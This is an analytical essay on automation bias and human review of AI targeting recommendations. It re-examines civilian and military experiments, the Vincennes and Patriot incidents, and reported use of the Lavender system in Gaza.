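If an analyst first estimates 10 civilians, the software estimates 2 and the analyst then changes the estimate to 6, the weight given to the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the analyst ignored the advice, and 1 means that the analyst adopted it completely.

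Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied how AI advice influenced the judgement of 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each session had a time limit. The AI improved the estimates overall, though some of the gain could come from practice, since everyone did the assisted session second. In about 7 per cent of cases, experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice. The time limit did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger because hurried experts moved further towards the AI's estimate. Even without the limit, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did.

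Rosbach and colleagues cite other research in which people relied on automation less when time was short. Cao and colleagues (2023) varied how long people had before and after seeing the advice, but later papers disagree about the result. According to Swaroop and colleagues, less time to reconsider usually reduced reliance. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies with 19,774 participants, report that it increased the advice's influence. Because these summaries conflict, the experiment is weak evidence for either effect. Time pressure increases reliance in some tasks, but a force would have to test its own system to learn whether it does so there.

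### Accuracy and agreement

Early studies often found that people made more accurate decisions when the AI's advice came with an explanation. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in these studies the AI alone was more accurate than people working either alone or with its advice. An explanation could therefore have improved people's accuracy simply by making them agree with the AI more often.

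Bansal and colleagues chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers, who either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law-school entrance test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, and those who also saw an explanation 88 per cent. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other tasks either, even when a person had written them.

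On the beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, a difference hidden in the averages. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes there without help. The confidence scores seem to have been useful partly because the researchers had adjusted the scores for reviews to match the model's real accuracy, which the original scores had reflected poorly.

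A gain in average accuracy does not show whether people have learned to spot bad advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points out that the same gain can come from accepting correct advice more often or from telling correct and incorrect advice apart. A better test measures how often people accept each kind of advice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) analysed 122 low-confidence questions and found that people adopted the AI's suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent of the time when it was wrong, so they had only a limited ability to tell the difference.

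Explanations written by language models have produced a similar pattern. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely on predictions more, mostly when the predictions were wrong, and accuracy did not meaningfully change. Participants who saw the most persuasive version also took much longer, without becoming more accurate. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It also cites research in which explanations helped because they showed where the model's reasoning differed from the person's own.

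In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues tested explanations in a board-style game and a simulated radiology task. With explanations, people worked faster and were often more accurate, but their automation bias did not fall and sometimes rose. A headquarters could miss this problem if it looked only at speed and average accuracy.

The most encouraging result comes from *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which tested people who reviewed court cases with an AI assistant. They generally did better than either unassisted people or the assistant alone. They caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations, and the gains from good advice outweighed the losses from the bad advice they followed. The reviewers judged each legal requirement separately. An officer could similarly make separate checks of what the depot contains, how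 old the photograph is and who lives nearby, since a mistake is much harder to find in a single overall rank.

### Making people think before they see the advice

In most of these experiments people could accept the advice with almost no effort. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried to change that. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient that contained the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI failed to recognise that ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so anyone who compared the list with the photograph could find the omission.

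Some designs showed the advice and explanation immediately. Others, which the researchers call cognitive forcing, made people either answer first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click to request it. When the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time if they saw the advice immediately and 27 per cent of the time with a forcing design. People who had no AI found it 49 per cent of the time. Forcing reduced the share who followed the wrong advice from 64 to 48 per cent.

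Across all the meals, people scored about the same with the forcing designs (57 per cent) as with immediate advice (56 per cent), compared with 42 per cent without AI. Since people using the forcing designs did better when the advice was wrong, they must have rejected slightly more correct advice. In targeting, rejecting some correct advice in order to catch more errors is usually worthwhile for a building, which can wait for another check, but less so for a launcher that is about to fire.

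The more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when its advice was wrong. They also rated the forcing designs as more complex. A military that chose its screens by user preference could therefore end up with those that help users catch the fewest errors.

Swaroop and colleagues tested one of these designs under time limits, which Buçinca and colleagues had not done. Requiring a first answer reduced the share of flawed advice that people followed from 59 to 44 per cent and added 14 seconds per puzzle. In an exploratory analysis of people who had seen a mixture of designs, the requirement helped mainly those who were prone to follow bad advice. Their accuracy on hard puzzles rose from 55 to 70 per cent, while others gained little and took longer. People's behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted their behaviour in the next ten, so instructors might be able to identify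 in training who needs slowing down.

People can also become anchored to their first answer. Romeo and Conti describe a study of medical diagnosis in which people who decided before seeing the AI's advice sometimes stuck to their own judgement when the AI disagreed, and tended to trust it too much afterwards when it agreed. In another study they review, people selecting job candidates checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly after learning that it could make errors, and thorough checking improved their decisions. Stressing their responsibility for the outcome had no significant effect on their checking.

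Another option is to hide the recommendation from the person checking it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* also tested having people answer parts of a question without directly seeing the model's answers, and this did not produce the same pattern of overreliance. A headquarters could ask one analyst to count the vehicles in a photograph and another to date the photograph, without telling either how the software had ranked the site.

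### The time available for a thousand targets

Suppose a force wants to review 1,000 recommended targets in 24 hours, and 50 of the recommendations are wrong. The staffing and error figures in this example are invented unless attributed to a named study. Working without breaks, one approving officer would have about 86 seconds for each target, while twenty reviewers would have about 29 person-minutes for each. Keeping 20 reviewers on duty around the clock would take 60 people on eight-hour shifts.

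If there are 50 errors, a review that catches 80 per cent of them misses 10, while one that catches 40 per cent misses 30. The only visible difference between the two may be that the second review finishes sooner.

The puzzle results from Swaroop and colleagues give a rough idea of what speed might cost. If reviewers let errors through at the rates at which participants followed flawed advice, the numbers would be as follows:

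| Way of working | Seconds per target | Hours for 1,000 targets | Errors approved, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first, no timers | 76 | 21.1 | 20 or 21 |
| Advice first, timers | 41 | 11.4 | 29 or 30 |
| Own answer first, timers | 55 | 15.3 | 22 |

Answering before seeing the advice takes just under four more hours of one person's time than seeing the advice first under time pressure, and it prevents seven or eight wrong approvals. Real reviewers would have different rates, but the extra staff time would have to be many times greater to justify accepting the additional errors.

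Reading explanations takes up a larger share of review time when there are fewer reviewers. At 30 seconds each, explanations for 1,000 targets take 500 minutes, which is about a third of the single officer's time but less than 2 per cent of the time available to 20 reviewers. If the explanations raised the share of errors caught from 40 to 80 per cent, they would prevent 20 wrong approvals, or one for every 25 minutes of reading. If they only made reviewers more willing to agree with the computer, the 500 minutes would be better spent on 17 more reviews of 29 minutes each.

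A high rejection rate does not prove that a review works. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people adopted 77 per cent of correct suggestions and 61 per cent of wrong ones. If reviewers accepted recommendations at those rates, and 50 of 1,000 recommended targets were wrong, they would reject nearly 240 targets, of which about 220 would be correct. About 30 errors would remain among the 760 or so approved targets, so the error rate would fall only from 5 to 4 per cent. To find out whether its review works, a force would have to check a sample of both approved and rejected targets against better evidence.

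Reviewers also do not have to divide their time evenly among targets. The 20 reviewers could spend 20 minutes on each of 900 targets and still have 108 minutes for each of the other 100. This helps only if the 100 are chosen on some basis other than the software's ranking, such as an old record or a disagreement between two sources.

### How far the tasks resemble a command post

Wrong advice was common in these experiments. The AI was wrong about 16 per cent of the reviews in the study by Bansal and colleagues and a quarter of the meals in the one by Buçinca and colleagues, and 40 per cent of the puzzle advice was wrong or inferior. Participants had many chances to learn to be careful, and Bansal and colleagues told theirs after each answer whether they had been right. An officer whose software is wrong in one case out of 20, and who may never learn which one, has less reason to stay alert.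 Romeo and Conti cite earlier findings that users check a system less when they see it as highly reliable. In this respect, the experiments probably make human review look better than it would be in a headquarters.

Officers in a headquarters have some advantages over online workers, who decide alone using only the information on the screen. If there is time, an officer can ask for a new photograph, telephone the unit that reported the target or consult a lawyer. Laboratory tasks with 41 or 76 seconds per item leave out most of these checks, so they resemble the single officer with 86 seconds much more closely than the 20 reviewers with 29 minutes.

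Professional experience reduces the harm from wrong computer advice but does not eliminate it. In a study of 27 radiologists reading mammograms, reviewed by Romeo and Conti, wrong AI advice cut accuracy from about 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced and from about 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced. Other researchers have tested soldiers and cadets on tasks involving aircraft and simulated strikes. The participants in most of the other experiments had minutes or hours of practice, and the missile planners improved noticeably between their first and second runs, which suggests that they were still learning the task.

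Mistakes in these experiments could not kill anyone, and a bonus of a few dollars is a weak substitute for responsibility for people's lives. Higher stakes might make officers more careful, but in one experiment in the same review, people doing a high-risk version of a task trusted a warning system that was only 70 per cent reliable more than people doing a low-risk version did. Most sessions also lasted well under an hour, so they provide little evidence about how officers would decide ten hours into a night shift.

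Romeo and Conti searched for studies of automation bias, over-reliance and other cognitive biases, so their collection may underrepresent research in which people ignored good advice. It does include experiments that found no general tendency to defer to the machine. In one, participants deciding whether to end teachers' contracts were more likely to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than when a teacher with a similar score had a Dutch one. An officer who already suspects everyone in a district might likewise accept the software's nominations there and question them elsewhere. The officer's overall approval rate could then look moderate even though the targets in that district had hardly been checked.

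## Experiments with soldiers and officer cadets

Only a few experiments have tested how members of the armed forces use a computer's advice in a military decision. The participants were Israeli military personnel, American and Australian officer cadets, and senior American officers. None of these groups simply did what the computer recommended, and the Australians largely ignored it, contrary to what many legal scholars expect. But in both cadet experiments the computer was wrong about as often as it was right, so participants lost little by ignoring it, far less than an officer would lose by ignoring a system that is right 19 times out of 20.

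### Strike approvals by Israeli personnel

The largest of these studies is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published online in July. Shereshevsky, the legal scholar who objects that his colleagues assume deference without evidence, ran it with the political scientist Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgia Tech. According to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, officers might defer to AI-generated intelligence because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human assessments because AI has limitations and it is unclear who is accountable for its mistakes.

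The team built a close replica of a real decision-support system for targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants decided whether to approve simulated strikes, using intelligence that came either from the system or from human analysts. Shereshevsky reports that they approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human analysts, especially when the strike would cause a lot of civilian harm. Giving participants more detailed information removed the difference.

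The abstract calls this extra information "explainable AI". According to a reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), it consisted of three points of source data shown with each strike scenario in the second experiment. If so, participants saw what went into the recommendation but not how the system weighed it.

The effect of the source data on the quality of the decisions is much less clear. The abstract gives no effect sizes, and neither it nor Shereshevsky's summary mentions a time limit or a correct answer for each scenario. Without a correct answer, an experiment can show that people prefer one source to another, but not that they trust either too much or too little. Suppose officers approve 90 of 100 strikes proposed by analysts and 80 of 100 proposed by software, but only 70 of each 100 are sound. The officers would trust the software less than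 the analysts, yet still approve at least ten of its unsound proposals.

The finding of "no evidence of automation bias" therefore means only that participants did not favour the machine over a human analyst, contrary to some critics' predictions. It does not show whether they checked the machine's proposals well enough. It is also unclear whether the source data helped participants recognise good proposals or just made them readier to approve all of them, as explanations did in some of the civilian experiments.

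The officers' extra caution about the system's targets when expected civilian harm is high need not be a bias. An officer might think that a target has a 90 per cent chance of being real if an analyst identified it and an 80 per cent chance if the system did. If the building stands alone, both chances may be good enough. If 20 people live next door, the proportionality rule requires a greater expected military advantage, and the officer could reasonably approve only the analyst's target. A small difference in confidence would then produce a large difference in approvals when many civilians are at risk. Whether the difference in confidence was justified depends on how accurate the system and the analysts were.

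The same reader reports that people who wanted revenge on the adversary, men, and people with conservative political views tended to approve more strikes. People who knew more about technology were more certain of their decisions. If these results hold in a headquarters, which strikes go ahead depends partly on who is on shift, whatever the source of the intelligence.

Another reader doubts that people behave the same way when researchers are not watching, since press reports from Gaza describe approvals in as little as 20 seconds. An officer could prefer human analysts and still approve a software recommendation quickly, so the experiment's findings and the press reports can both be accurate. Shereshevsky describes the experiment as a single study with clear limitations.

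### Identifying aircraft at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point a task with right answers. The cadets saw pictures of aircraft and had to identify each as friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and the shape of its tail. They first practised on five aircraft with feedback and no time limit. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had either 10 or 7 seconds and saw only part of each aircraft. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features could be completely hidden.

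After giving an answer, cadets usually received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. In about one round in nine they received no advice, and their first answer was final. In some rounds they read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" in identifying aircraft under such conditions, and in others that it was still being tested. The advice was equally likely to be right or wrong under either description.

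The design comes from Horowitz and Kahn, who used it in a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries and published the results in 2024. They found that a little knowledge of AI could make people trust it too much, while people who knew more were better calibrated. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with the 702 respondents from that survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

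The main results cover only the easier rounds in which the advice came from AI, because participants could check the advice against the picture only in those rounds.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of switching when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

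Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias than the civilians and about equally prone to algorithm aversion. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second depends on how they counted.

### What the West Point percentages count

The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there should be about 524 such rounds, close to the 516 in the table. The advice was wrong in about half of them, roughly 258. Cadets switched to the wrong advice in 20 of these, or 7.8 per cent, close to the statistical model's 8.3 per cent. The same calculation gives 18 per cent for civilians.

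Even these figures include people whose first answer already matched the AI's wrong advice. If someone called a friendly aircraft hostile and the AI then gave the same answer, the method counts keeping that answer as correctly rejecting wrong advice, because the person didn't switch. Only people whose first answer was right could switch to a wrong one on the AI's advice, and the cadets were right more often. In practice they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft, while the civilians identified 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing.

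If both groups did equally well in the timed rounds, wrong advice contradicted a right answer about 200 times for the cadets and about 415 times for the civilians. On that assumption, the cadets gave up about 10 per cent of these right answers and the civilians about 35 per cent. These estimates are rough because the time limit probably lowered accuracy, but they suggest that the published percentages understate the cadets' advantage.

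It also suggests that the advantage arises because a person who is guessing has little reason to defend a first answer against an adviser, particularly one that has been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and still found that cadets switched to wrong advice less often, so skill at the task may not be the whole explanation.

The figures for rejecting right advice have a bigger problem. The cadets received right advice in about 258 rounds, and the study counts 229 of these, nearly nine in ten, as rejections. But a cadet can reject right advice only after giving a wrong answer, and at their practice accuracy the cadets would have been wrong in only about 60 of the 258 rounds. Most of the 229 must therefore be rounds in which the cadet answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed. The true number of rejections might be around 30 out of 60.

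Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. They infer that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not make them less reluctant to take good advice. The counts cannot support the comparison or the inference, because they include so many people who had no reason to change their answer. The researchers acknowledge part of this problem, noting that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own first answer.

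They have good reason to care about rejected advice. They cite the USS Vincennes, writing that its combat system correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian before the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. Wood, however, blames the disaster partly on overconfidence in that system. If experts can disagree about which error led to such a well-known disaster, records of real strikes will rarely show which error occurred, so experiments with known answers are worth running.

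### Why the cadets did better

The cadets differed from the civilians in several ways besides their military education. They took the test in May 2025, about three years after the civilians and after chatbots had become common. All attended an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. Twenty-eight per cent of the cadets were women, compared with 57 per cent of the civilians. The cadets volunteered through the director of a course they were taking, for a bonus of 0.1 per cent of the course's points. Fewer than half of those invited finished the survey.

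Kahn and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. They accept that the cadets' greater familiarity with AI is partly due to the later date. The cadets knew more about AI and were also more wary of it. On balance, the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, whereas the civilians agreed.

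In the headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), Defense One attributes the cadets' result to training, but the experiment did not test this because the researchers did not train some cadets and leave others untrained. If education about AI protected people, those who scored higher on the study's index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience should have followed wrong advice less often, but the index had no significant effect. Military training in general, selection for the academy or greater care with the task could all explain the result equally well.

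One difference between the groups bears directly on how a force describes its software. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing and 4.6 per cent of the time when it was still being tested. Whether it was a human or an algorithm made almost no difference. For the civilians, neither description mattered much. (The study's summary tables put the overall rates of switching about twice as high for both groups, so the contrast is more reliable than the exact levels.)

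Kahn and colleagues see this as the kind of justified confidence that West Point teaches, and it is sensible to give more weight to a tested system. In this experiment, though, the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. The cadets had only the description to go on, and it made them more willing to switch. An officer who reads "validated" on a screen is in the same position unless the screen also shows the test results and the conditions in which the system was tested.

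The experiment also leaves out errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the software raised no alarm. Participants always answered before they saw any advice, so they could not learn to depend on alerts. In targeting, an officer who has learned to wait for warnings may not look for a school that the software has failed to flag.

### Labels on a gunner's screen

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes two rounds of experiments in 2024 on software that labels what a camera sees. The participants were 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each played a gunner who controls a remote weapon from a shelter 500 metres away and protects colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In each of 12 video clips, about 20 seconds long, a stranger appeared and produced a rifle,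 a handgun, a camera or a phone. Participants could shoot by clicking a mouse, but their orders allowed this only after they had positively identified hostile intent.

Some clips had no labels. The others had labels that imitated those of a commercial product, Athena AI, and were either accurate or wrong. The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether participants decided correctly. On clear footage, participants were correct 78.6 per cent of the time with accurate labels, 78.2 per cent with none and 75.9 per cent with wrong ones. The researchers suspected that the weapons were too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the footage for the second round. The labels again had no significant effect.

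That second round had only 27 participants, too few to rule out an effect large enough to matter in practice. In one set of blurred clips, the modelled share of correct decisions about an armed man in uniform was 87 per cent with a wrong label and 70 per cent with no label, and even this difference was not statistically significant. Participants said that labels affected them more when the picture was poor. A pilot study in 2023 had suggested that labels have some influence.

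The errors in this experiment deserve more attention than the researchers give them. They report that decisions were correct 96 per cent of the time when participants should have held fire and 69 per cent when they should have fired, and infer that participants hesitated to shoot. Their statistical model suggests the opposite. For clear footage with a wrong label, it estimates that participants decided correctly about a man in uniform 94 per cent of the time if he held a rifle but only 32 per cent if he held a camera, which means they shot the man with the camera about two times in three. The two sets of figures seem consistent only if participants were right 96 per cent of the times they held fire and 69 per cent of the times they fired. In that case, nearly a third of their shots were at someone without a weapon.

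The researchers chose a camera with an unusual shape because soldiers and software both encounter unfamiliar objects in war. An accurate label could have prevented a wrongful shooting in this situation, but accurate labels did not significantly help. Participants were highly confident in both their right and wrong decisions, and more confident when the footage was blurred than when it was clear.

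Their disregard for the labels is understandable. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues note in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that the briefing had warned participants that labels could be wrong, and that people tend to trust their own eyes over an unfamiliar tool. Many participants said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. This was a sound decision, since the experiment included as many wrong labels as accurate ones. The researchers recommend that future experiments use labels that are right about 80 per cent of the time, which would show whether people also discard a tool worth using.

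Participants also needed little help with speed. Several found the 20-second clips too long and felt no urgency. A label is most useful to someone who has little time to look, but these gunners could watch the stranger approach and see the object come out before deciding.

### What senior officers say they would trust

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers who were further into their careers than the cadets. They were studying at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, and most were between 36 and 55 years old. He used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a description and uses people's ratings to estimate how much each feature matters. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war and rated their trust in it on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to values from 0 to 1.

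Civilian deaths had the largest effect on trust. Average trust was 0.47 for technologies that caused the most civilian deaths, and going from the fewest deaths to the most reduced trust by 0.31. Average trust was also higher at the highest level of precision (0.70) than at the lowest (0.59). Officers trusted systems that shared control with a person (0.68) more than fully autonomous ones (0.59), and they trusted regulated systems more than unregulated ones. Whether the regulation was American or international made no significant difference, nor did it matter whether China or Russia had the same technology. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, no matter how good it was.

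Lushenko argues that these results contradict claims that soldiers defer uncritically to machines. They show that experienced officers have demanding standards in principle, but the officers were giving an opinion about a technology rather than acting on its recommendation. An officer can want 95 per cent accuracy and still approve a target from a system whose accuracy nobody has measured. The officers in the study also knew in advance how many civilians the technology would kill and how precise it was, which an officer reviewing a target is trying to find out.

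Lushenko presents the survey as evidence about strategic decisions, such as whether to use force abroad, and expects similar attitudes at lower levels of command. The technologies he described were ground-based, airborne or in space, and their tasks included strikes, relaying communications and protecting troops. Few of these resemble software that ranks targets, so the survey is better evidence of what officers want from military AI in general than of how they would treat a ranking.

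### Routine, fatigue, fear, rank and quotas

None of these experiments lasted long enough for the software to become routine. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the Australian session about 20. A third of the clips in the Australian session had wrong labels, so a participant was likely to see one within the first few minutes. An officer who reviews ten recommendations from a system that is wrong in only one case out of 20 has a 60 per cent chance of seeing no errors, so the loss of trust that the Australian participants described might never happen.

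As in the civilian experiments, frequent errors probably made participants more alert to wrong advice than officers using a reliable system would be. They may also have made participants less willing to use good advice.

A tired reviewer may accept the recommendation to save effort, or may cling to a first impression because reconsidering it also takes effort. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues note that their participants did not get tired, whereas real operations can last for hours, and Lushenko acknowledges that his survey did not reproduce the lack of sleep and the anxiety of a crisis. The time limits in the West Point experiment come closest to battlefield pressure, but they applied to every test round. Without an untimed comparison group, nobody can tell how many of the mistakes were due to haste.

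Fear is harder to reproduce in an experiment, and the little evidence about it concerns aircraft. Brookings' *Trust but verify* describes a 2017 article by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, who found that soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops on the ground were under fire. Drone operators disputed the finding. People may therefore be less willing to depend on a machine when there is danger, and more willing if they have experience operating one. Of the 81 Australian participants, only four said they had been in combat, and only ten had operated a remote weapon, in training or on a mission.

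Participants in the cadet experiments also decided alone, with no commander to persuade or subordinate to consult. Rank can change a decision without changing anyone's opinion of the software. A captain who doubts a recommendation may approve it because a colonel has endorsed the system, or may consult a lawyer who finds the missing evidence. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, senior commanders are at fault, rather than the operator's psychology. They suggest experiments with teams, and with sergeants and longer-serving officers.

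The cadets had no quota to meet either. They could keep their own answer or hold fire without falling behind, because the next aircraft or clip appeared either way. By contrast, if a headquarters must deliver 50 approved targets by evening and the software has proposed 60, its reviewers can reject only ten, no matter how sceptical they are or how many of the 60 are wrong.

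## Reports and strike records from forces that use these systems

To judge whether an officer trusted the software too much or too little in a real strike, an investigator has to know what the screen showed, what the officer concluded from it and what the target really was. Investigators could establish most of this for air-defence accidents in 1988 and 2003. Outsiders studying the systems that nominate and rank targets today have mainly press interviews, official statements and counts of strikes.

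### The USS Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

The Aegis system on the Vincennes and the Patriot air-defence system both date from the 1980s. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) notes that both included expert systems, an early form of AI that follows rules people have written. Operators could set either system to fire automatically.

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship shot it down about seven minutes later. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that crew members had reported a military transponder code and an aircraft descending towards them, but the ship's data tapes showed a civilian code and a steady climb. The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to misread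 their information.

The tapes partly support both Wood's account of this disaster and the conflicting account by Kahn and colleagues. Aegis had collected the right data, as Kahn and colleagues stress, although it left the crew to identify the type of aircraft. But the large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so he relied on others to read it from smaller displays. A better interface, which Wood considers more important than explanations, might have let him see for himself that the aircraft was climbing.

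On 23 March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both airmen. The software had wrongly classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to accept that classification. Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of an American F/A-18 that the system had wrongly classified as a ballistic missile. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the batteries operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software.

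That training suited a heavy missile attack. But Iraq fired few ballistic missiles in this war, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. Nearly everything the radars detected was therefore friendly, and even a tiny error rate would produce some false alarms. Teaching crews to trust their displays made the Patriot errors more likely, although it could have helped on the Vincennes.

Nobody disputed afterwards what the aircraft were, and investigators had access to the crews and equipment. The Israeli military has published no comparable records for Gaza, and the two sides often disagree about whether a man who was killed was a fighter.

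### What six officers said about Lavender

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, is the best-known account of the Lavender system. Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had all served in the war and used AI to generate targets. They said that in the first weeks of the war the army relied almost completely on Lavender, which marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers could adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence or checking why it had marked someone.

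One of the six officers said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. The officers said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, including some where the person had only a loose connection to an armed group or none. According to Abraham, the army usually attacked the men it targeted at home, often at night with their families present, because they were easier to find there.

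Lavender reportedly gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, according to Fortune (2024), which could not verify the claims. High scores made people potential targets, so the length of the list depended on where the army set the threshold. According to Elliott's *Expedient or Reckless* (2024), the sources also said that the signals-intelligence unit widened the search criteria early in the war. The figure of 37,000 therefore reflects one setting of the system at one time and is not a count of people the army attacked.

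The 10 per cent presumably refers to people on the list, which would mean that about 3,700 of the 37,000 were listed wrongly. It can hardly be the share of all civilians that the system wrongly marked, because 10 per cent of Gaza's adult civilians would be far more than 37,000. No published test shows how the army arrived at the figure or whether it still held after the criteria changed.

The officer who reported spending 20 seconds on each target also said he handled "dozens" a day, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). At that rate, three dozen targets would take 12 minutes, and a hundred would take little more than half an hour. Unless he had a great deal of other work, the number of targets does not explain why he was so quick. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests a mix of automation bias, pressure to approve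 targets and fatigue. A simpler explanation, from Abraham's account, is that the army didn't require a longer check.

A longer check would have taken a lot of work, but it was possible. A team of 100 reviewers working eight hours a day could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 people in about a month and a half.

### The Israeli denials and the arithmetic of review

The Israeli military told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people. Elliott, a war-crimes researcher, points out that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews. Tal Mimran, an Israeli legal scholar, says lawyers and commanders sometimes reject what the software proposes.

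Elliott thinks both accounts can be true, because the military describes what the tools are for and how review is supposed to work, while the officers describe what happened in the first weeks of the war. Calling Lavender a database does not settle how it was used, since officers can treat a database entry as a decision if their superiors allow it.

Elliott argues that careful review was implausible, citing the air force's figure of 3,600 targets struck in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Mimran estimated that the responsible command had at most about 50 lawyers, and Elliott guesses that ten were on duty at any time. But at that rate, ten lawyers would have nearly 17 minutes for each target, about 50 times the officer's 20 seconds. That is too little time to investigate a difficult case, but it might be enough to read a well-prepared folder. The calculation also assumes that every target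 needed a new review, although Elliott accepts that staff had probably validated some before the war.

Cox, a former military lawyer, commented under the article that not every target needs a lawyer's review and that well-trained commanders can handle many cases. He also objected to relying on unnamed sources, who may be biased or know only part of the process. Elliott answered that Israel had no troops on the ground in Gaza in those first days, so few of the targets could have been urgent enough to justify a shortened check.

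The testimony has some value, even though Cox's warning about sources is sound. Six people who did the work can establish that a practice existed where they served, but not how common it was, and the 20-second figure comes from only one of them. Israeli personnel showed an aversion to software in an experiment, which is one reason to ask whether he was typical. Records of when each officer opened and approved a file would show whether he was, if the system keeps them, but outsiders have no access to them.

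### Later investigations and the demand for targets

The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials for an investigation published in December 2024. According to Ynetnews's summary, Israel used up its pre-war target list within days and then relied heavily on AI to find more targets. Six officers told the Times that the databases, including Lavender, sometimes contained outdated information. An officer who looked only at a man's database entry, even for several minutes, could still send a bomb to an address the man had left.

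*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) reports that an order issued on the first day of the war let officers endanger up to 20 people in each airstrike. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, The Washington Post reported that the limit rose from one to 15 civilians for each high-level Hamas operative. The two reports may describe different orders or kinds of target. Either change could have raised civilian deaths even if Israel had chosen every target without software, so the death toll alone is not enough to determine how much the software contributed.

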